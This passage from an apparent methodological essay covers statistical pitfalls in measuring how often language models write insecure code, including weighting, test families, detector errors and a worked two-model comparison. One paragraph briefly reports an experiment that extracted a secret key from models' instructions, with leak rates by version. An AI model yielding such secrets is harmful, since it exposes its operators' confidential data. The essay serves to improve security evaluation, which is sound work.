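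Severity scores are also partly a matter of convention. Adding them treats one vulnerability rated 9 as equal in harm to three rated 3, which a scale from 0 to 10 doesn't guarantee. The choice of weights can change the result substantially. If log injection counted a third as much as each of Veracode's other three types, the average pass rate for July 2026 would be 57% instead of 49%. A study that uses severity weights should also report the unweighted counts.

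### Merging and splitting categories

Averages also depend on how weaknesses are grouped into categories. Veracode's four types come from three levels of the CWE catalogue: cross-site scripting is a variant, SQL injection and log injection are bases, and weak cryptography is a class. Under MITRE's pillars, the first three fall under improper neutralisation and cryptography belongs to another pillar. Averaging the October results by pillar gives 63% instead of 50%, because cryptography then has half the weight instead of a quarter.

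The choice of categories also affects statistical tests. A *chi-squared test* compares each observed count O with the count E expected if the models did not differ, and adds up (O − E)²/E. Suppose one model produces 30 SQL injection faults and 10 cross-site scripting faults, and another produces 10 and 30. Each expected count is 20, so the statistic is 4 × 100/20 = 20, with a p-value below 0.0001. If the study uses OWASP's "injection" category, which includes both weaknesses, each model has 40 faults and the difference disappears.

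Splitting categories can also hide a difference between models. Suppose that 24 of one model's 100 outputs are vulnerable, compared with 12 of another model's 100. With two categories, vulnerable and secure, the chi-squared statistic is 4.88 and the p-value is 0.03. If we split the vulnerable outputs into 12 weakness types, each with two outputs from the first model and one from the second, the statistic is still 4.88, but the p-value rises to 0.96 because the test has 12 degrees of freedom instead of one.

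That second p-value is unreliable anyway, because the expected counts are only 1.5. Fisher's exact test or a permutation test, which shuffles the model labels many times, can handle such sparse tables, but neither can make up for the lack of data. Testing each type separately does not help much either, because running more tests raises the chance of a false positive.

Sparse categories are common in security benchmarks. SecurityEval, as Yan and colleagues used it, has 121 tasks for 69 weakness types, fewer than two per type. Their breakdown of SecCodePLT by type also rests on few outputs, because it includes only those for which the model's own hint was relevant and precise. For CodeLlama-7B, that leaves 126 outputs. The published rates imply that ten of these were vulnerable, each with a different weakness type. The 25% rate for CWE-74 is one of four outputs, and the 8.3% rate for faulty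 certificate checks (CWE-295) is one of 12.

Yan and colleagues conclude from this breakdown that precise hints work well against cross-site scripting but less well against path traversal, in which an attacker reaches files outside the permitted folder. For CodeLlama-7B, both rates are 11.1%, or one of nine outputs.

Researchers can often get usable numbers only by merging weakness types with few cases into their parent class. As with other choices in the analysis, they have to decide on these groups before they see the results.

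### A common taxonomy or weights that follow the use

Some of this confusion would go away if every study used the same weakness categories. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 had a target rate of 4.2% on SecCodePLT and 27.3% on SecurityEval, and Yan and colleagues attribute such gaps to the different weakness types in the two benchmarks. Only three types appear in all three benchmarks they used. With shared categories and published counts for each, a reader could compare two studies on the types they have in common. Fixed category weights would also stop a company from choosing weights that make its own model look better.

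Fixed category weights would be wrong for most users, and the WildCode conversations illustrate how far real use can be from an even mix. WildCode examined 3,032 conversations with random number generation, 970 with SQL and 264 with hash functions. It found weak random numbers in 17 cases, possible SQL injection in 61 and insecure hashing or encryption in 54, giving failure rates of about 0.6%, 6.3% and 20.5%. The simple average of these rates is 9.1%, but the average weighted by the number of conversations in each category is 3.1%.

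These weights describe users of one chatbot in 2023 and 2024. The researchers also checked by hand whether the uses of random numbers affected security, which lowered the rate for that weakness. The weights measure frequency, not harm, and one badly stored password database can do more harm than a thousand dice games with flawed random numbers.

The two proposals can be used together, with a taxonomy to label faults and weights to average the results across labels. Both depend on studies publishing the number of tasks and failures for each specific weakness type. Readers can merge specific types into broader classes or apply their own weights, but they can't split a published total for "injection" into SQL injection and cross-site scripting.

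## Minimum standards for a credible security claim

Several groups have published rules that apply to studies of generated code. Most of the advice covers study design and reporting, with much less on how to turn flagged outputs into a defensible number.

### What published guidelines ask for

*Chasing Shadows*, a February 2026 security conference paper by Evertz, Risse and colleagues, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. It looked for nine pitfalls, such as training data that may contain the test questions. Every paper had at least one, and authors discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls in their own work. The most common was a model name too vague to identify the exact version. It fully affected 53 papers, none of which discussed it.

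A vague model name can hide large differences between versions of the model. Evertz and colleagues found such differences in experiments that measured how often models leaked a secret, rather than the security of generated code. They put a secret key in a model's instructions and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. For CodeLlama, the figure rose from 18.2% to 69.5% when they ran a heavily compressed copy of the model.

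Papers on secure code generation did better than average, with 8 of a possible 45 pitfalls present (17.8%), but there were only five such papers. The list of nine pitfalls also leaves out most statistical errors. A paper could avoid all nine and still treat 1,000 outputs for ten tasks as 1,000 independent results. Evertz and colleagues recommend checking an LLM judge's labels by hand on a "statistically meaningful subset", but they don't say how large that subset should be.

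Tessa and colleagues end *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* with seven principles. Six concern evaluation:

- State what the attacker can do.
- Test with hostile prompts.
- Measure security and function together.
- Require several detectors to agree.
- Report how results vary between tasks and weakness types.
- Measure the precision and recall of any LLM judge.

The seventh calls for models that reason about security, which is a research goal, not a measurement rule. The advice to reject a program if any detector flags it is safe only if researchers know how often each detector flags good code.

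*The Iceberg of Pitfalls in LLM-Based Secure Code Generation* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a short position paper, compares how five methods were originally tested. For example, SVEN's developers used 60 scenarios and CodeQL, PromSec's used their own data with Bandit and another analyser, and CodeGuard+'s used 91 prompts with CodeQL and Sonar. A security rate of 80% therefore means something different in each paper.

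The position paper also argues that SVEN's joint rate of 29.1% is an upper bound, because more analysers would lower it. This holds only for the measured rate, since the true rate could be above 29.1% if CodeQL rejected some secure programs.

*Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025; last revised June 2026) separates what researchers *must* do from what they *should* do. Researchers must justify their benchmark and their measure, and "others used it" is not enough. They should, but need not, repeat the experiment, test differences with methods such as McNemar's test, and use a power analysis to choose the number of repeats. A study could therefore compare two models by their averages alone without breaking any requirement on this point.

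In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, which distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, measured on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy* across the wider set of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. NIST also demonstrates a regression that estimates each question's difficulty along with each model's ability. It gives narrower intervals, but only if its extra assumptions hold. NIST tried it on 22 models and three benchmarks whose questions have known answers, so the trial did not cover detection errors, such as those of a detector that misses two-thirds of the faults.

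A second NIST document, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, was still a draft in early 2026 and was open for comment until the end of March. According to the trade publication Executive Gov, the draft recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising beyond what a benchmark covers.

Governments have also published joint advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends checking automatic scores against human judgements on a representative sample, running several trials and using a power analysis to choose the number of tasks. It does not cover how to interpret results, and it excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which arguably include tests of how often it writes insecure code. It also does not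 set priorities for teams with little money.

The network suggests tuning prompts on most of the tasks and keeping 20% to 30% for the final test, which is hard to do on small security benchmarks. For CWEval's 119 tasks, that leaves 24 to 36. Even with 36, an unpaired comparison can reliably detect only gaps of about 33 percentage points or more. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. Tuning on a different benchmark would avoid the problem.

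### A standard for each kind of claim

The table below sets out a minimum standard for the three kinds of claim that studies make. It is a synthesis that no organisation has adopted. Most of the items come from the guidelines above, but four are new: detector errors measured separately for each group, all four counts behind the joint rate, a declared family of tests, and explicit weights for weakness types. The division by kind of claim is also new.

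| Item | One rate | Two models | Two conditions | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population and main measure, chosen in advance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Readers take a rate on selected tasks for a rate on all code |
| Labels for flagged and unflagged code | One sample | A sample per model | A sample per condition | The detector's errors look like insecurity, or like a difference |
| Joint rate with all four counts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Broken code counts as secure |
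| Several outputs and wordings per task | Yes | Same wordings for both | Several versions of each condition | One lucky phrase or run decides the result |
| Uncertainty calculated over tasks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Repeats count as new evidence |
| Pairing by task | – | Yes | Yes | Differences in difficulty drown the comparison |
| Declared family of tests | If the study ranks rates | Yes | Yes | The luckiest of many results becomes the finding |
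| Rates by weakness type, with weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | The mix of tasks decides the result |
| Fixed model and tool versions | Yes | Same tools for both | Same model and tools | An update looks like a change in security |
| Released outputs and verdicts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody can find or correct a mistake |

A claim about one rate depends most on the first two items. *The Iceberg of Pitfalls* itself opens by stating that models write vulnerable code in 33% to 45% of generation tasks, without specifying the tasks, models or detector. A usable claim would name the tasks, the model version, the measure and the interval in one sentence.

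A description of the task population should also address whether the model has seen the tasks before. Researchers should report when the tasks became public and when the model's training data end. Prior exposure is easier to suspect than to demonstrate. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of each of 100 commit messages and 100 functions from a public vulnerability dataset, and no model completed any of them correctly.

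When a study compares two models, separate labels for each model's output matter most. When it compares two conditions, researchers must also test several versions of the condition. For example, a study of "security reminders" that uses one reminder has tested only that wording. If an analyser guided the method under test, the final verdicts must come from a check that can find faults the analyser misses. Researchers should adjust prompts only on tasks that they leave out of the final comparison.

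One output per task is enough if there are many tasks, although two or more help others plan their own studies.

Researchers who cannot meet the whole standard can make a weaker claim:

- "CodeQL flags 20% of these outputs" needs no labels and no functional tests, as long as nobody calls the flagged outputs vulnerable.
- "Model A did better on these 100 tasks" needs an interval for repeated runs only.
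- A claim about SQL injection alone needs no weights.
- "A one-letter change can make the code vulnerable" needs one confirmed example and enough reruns to rule out chance. It does not need a representative set of tasks.
- An exploratory study can skip the correction for multiple tests if it publishes every comparison and calls the interesting ones leads.

All of these claims still require fixed versions and released outputs, which take little effort to provide. Without them, readers can't check even a weak claim.

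### From flag rates to a corrected difference

A hypothetical comparison shows how the items work together. Researchers want to know whether Model G or Model H writes safer code. They choose 200 tasks, half about injection and half about cryptography, and write two wordings of each. Each model writes two programs per wording, which makes 800 programs per model.

**Raw flags.** The analyser flags 160 of Model G's programs (20%) and 240 of Model H's (30%). If all the outputs were independent, the 10-point gap would have a confidence interval of 6 to 14 points and a p-value below 0.00001, which would make Model G look clearly safer.

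To use tasks as the unit of analysis, the researchers calculate the share of each model's four programs that the analyser flagged on each task, then subtract Model G's share from Model H's. The 200 differences have a standard deviation of 0.43, so the standard error of their mean is 0.43/√200, or 3.0 percentage points. The confidence interval widens to 4–16 points, but Model G still looks safer.

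**Labels.** The researchers now pick one program per task from each model at random, and a reviewer labels these 400 programs without knowing which model wrote them or what the analyser found. Among Model G's 200 programs, the analyser missed 44 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 secure ones. Among Model H's, it missed 30 and wrongly flagged 18. Correcting for these errors raises the estimated vulnerability rate by (44 − 8)/200 = 18 points for Model G, to 38%, and by (30 − 18)/200 = 6 points for Model H, to 36%.

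To get an interval, the researchers calculate one number per task:

d = (share of H flagged − share of G flagged) + (y_H − f_H) − (y_G − f_G).

The two shares come from all the programs for the task, and y and f are, as before, the reviewer's and the analyser's verdicts on the labelled program. The mean of d is the corrected difference, and its spread across tasks reflects the choice of tasks, the randomness of the models and the limited number of labels together. The standard deviation is 0.59 and the standard error is 4.2 points. Model H's vulnerability rate could be from 10 points lower than Model G's to 6 points higher, so Model G's advantage has disappeared. The analyser caught 58% of Model H's vulnerabilities but 42% of Model G's, and it also raised more false alarms about Model H.

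**Working code.** In functional tests of all the programs, 55% of Model G's programs and 72% of Model H's worked. The share that worked and had no flag was 45% for Model G and 51% for Model H. These shares also need correcting with the labels. Of Model G's 200 labelled programs, 24 worked and had no flag but were vulnerable, and 4 worked and were secure despite a flag. The difference is 20 programs, or 10 points, which lowers the share that works and is secure to 35%. For Model H, the counts are 24 and 14, which lowers its share by 5 points to 46%. After this correction, Model H leads by 11 points, with an interval of 3 to 19 and a p-value of 0.006.

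Model H leads only because it solves more tasks. The share of working programs that are secure is 64% for both models (35/55 and 46/72). Model H also produces more programs that work but are vulnerable, 26% of the total compared with 20%.

Model H leads by 19 points on the injection tasks and by 3 on the cryptography tasks. For a team that spends 80% of its time on cryptography, the weighted lead is 6 points, with an interval of −3 to 15.

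**Family of tests.** Suppose the study tested five models and the researchers picked this pair from the ten possible ones after seeing the results. The Bonferroni threshold is then 0.005, so a p-value of 0.006 narrowly fails. The matching confidence interval runs from just below zero to 22 points.

| Step | Model G | Model H | H's lead in points (interval) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, independent outputs | 20% | 30% | −10 (−14 to −6) | G is safer |
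| Flag rate, calculated over tasks | 20% | 30% | −10 (−16 to −4) | G is safer, less certainly |
| Vulnerability rate, corrected with labels | 38% | 36% | +2 (−6 to +10) | No clear difference |
| Joint rate, corrected with labels | 35% | 46% | +11 (+3 to +19) | H is more often both working and secure |
| Joint rate, 80% cryptography | 38% | 44% | +6 (−3 to +15) | Not established for this team |
| Joint rate, one of ten pairs | 35% | 46% | +11 (−0.3 to +22) | A lead to test again |

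If the researchers had named this pair as their main comparison in advance, they could skip the last step. They could then write that, on tasks like these with both types weighted equally, Model H produced working and secure code for 11 percentage points more requests (interval 3 to 19), because more of its programs worked.

### Six studies measured against the standard

The next table records how six of the studies described earlier handled four of the items.

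| Study | Main measure | Check on the detector | Outputs per task and model | Treatment of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues | Outputs with the target weakness | CodeQL spot checks; 32 scenarios read by hand | Up to 25 | Warn that samples may be too small |
| Dai and colleagues | Working and secure outputs | Random sample of about 40, from one model | 1 | Give results for three analysers separately |
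| Firouzi and Ghafari | Outputs with the target weakness | All 1,080 outputs labelled | 10 | Kappa for 108 outputs labelled twice |
| Tessa and colleagues | Outputs that pass every check | Spot checks of the LLM judge | 10, or 1 for PromSec | Single runs |
| Mahmud and colleagues | Programs with an error | Two methods compared on 2,162 programs | 3 | Regression that groups programs by problem |
| Lunghi and colleagues | Working and secure outputs, over all tasks | 50 outputs labelled by two engineers | 1 or 3 | Tests paired by task, with Holm's correction |

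Lunghi and colleagues come closest to the standard. They paired every guided program with the unguided one for the same task and run, and corrected for multiple comparisons within each model, benchmark and measure. They reported the analysers' precision and recall for each model, specified the dated version of the LLM judge, and released the generated programs and the human labels.

Some of their p-values may still be too small. For the two models they ran three times, they combined the runs with a test that treats each run as a separate layer of data. If all three runs gave the same verdicts, this test would count 73 tasks as 219. The verdicts probably agreed often, because the runs were at temperature 0. Averaging the three runs for each task before testing would solve this.

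Firouzi and Ghafari did by far the most labelling, but all of it was for one model. Their error rates can be used to correct that model's vulnerability rate, but not to tell whether the analysers have the same error rates on another model's code. Tessa and colleagues kept empty responses in the denominator, so a method could not improve its score by refusing to answer, and they named the exact CodeQL and Bandit versions. But they identified their judge only as GPT-4o, a name that covered at least three versions when Evertz and colleagues ran their experiments.

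A missing item is a fault only if the paper's claim depends on it. Pearce and colleagues ran no functional tests and reported no interval for new tasks, but they needed neither to describe the results on their own 89 scenarios.

### What labelling costs

At an assumed ten minutes per label, human labelling would have taken about one or two working days for each of the smaller published audits and five weeks for the largest. These estimates help assess the most common objection to a standard like this, which is that human labels are too expensive. Sun and colleagues labelled 40 outputs, Dai and colleagues about as many, and CrowdStrike 85. Lunghi and colleagues had two people label 50 each, and Firouzi and Ghafari's reviewers produced 1,188 labels.

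The table shows what a given amount of effort can achieve. It assumes one labelled output per task, a vulnerability rate near 40% and, for the comparison, the same spread between tasks as in the example above.

| Labels per model | Margin for one rate | Hours | Margin for the gap between two models | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±14 points | 8 | ±17 points | 17 |
| 100 | ±10 | 17 | ±12 | 33 |
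| 200 | ±7 | 33 | ±8 | 67 |
| 400 | ±5 | 67 | ±6 | 133 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | 167 | ±4 | 333 |

An audit of 50 outputs can show that a detector misses most vulnerabilities, but it is too small to determine which of two similar models is safer. The worked example needed 400 labels. With a second reviewer for every tenth program, the labeling takes about 73 hours, or roughly two weeks for one person. That is a lot of work for a small team, but a modest amount for a company that publishes a ranking of its competitors' models.

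In an audit described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), two experts checked 50 random warnings from analysers and judged 43 false. That puts the share of false warnings between 74% and 93%. This is a useful result for about 17 hours of work, but auditing only warnings cannot reveal missed vulnerabilities.

Security tests can replace much of the human labelling. A test takes longer to write than a label, but it can be reused on code from every later model, while a label applies to only one program. CWEval and CodeSecEval already include such tests. People still need to label a small sample to find what the tests miss.

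Teams that can afford neither option can still publish flag rates, as long as they call them flag rates.

### Fast-moving models and large effects

Developers may replace a model before a careful study of it is finished, so it helps to prepare the slow parts in advance. The tasks, wordings, weights, tests and analysis code do not depend on the model, so a team that has them ready only needs to generate new outputs and label a sample. It can publish flag rates on the first day and corrected rates two weeks later.

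Hurrying also makes old results harder to use. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers on language models in software engineering. Of the 18 that used OpenAI's models and supplied their materials, only five had materials complete enough to run, and none of those five fully reproduced the published results. Baltes and colleagues recommend including an open model as a baseline, because others can run exactly the same model later. Releasing outputs also helps, because researchers can recheck them with a better detector after the model is no longer available.

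A finding about a prompt is more likely to apply to later models if it holds for several models from different developers, but it still has to be checked on each new one. Because models change quickly, some people assume that findings carry over to the next model. Evertz and colleagues found that researchers extended their results, at least in part, to models they had not tested in 34 of the 72 papers.

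The last objection, that large effects need no statistics, is partly right. Researchers don't need a p-value for DeepSeek-R1's refusals of requests that mention Falun Gong, for example. With an effect this large, they can also drop the power analysis and the correction for multiple tests.

They cannot drop the labels or the functional tests, because those guard against errors not caused by chance, such as FDSP's perfect security rate on broken servers. In the worked example, the false advantage of Model G had a p-value below 0.00001. A very large effect is often a reason to check the detector and the denominator first, since a broken measurement can produce such an effect more easily than a better model can.
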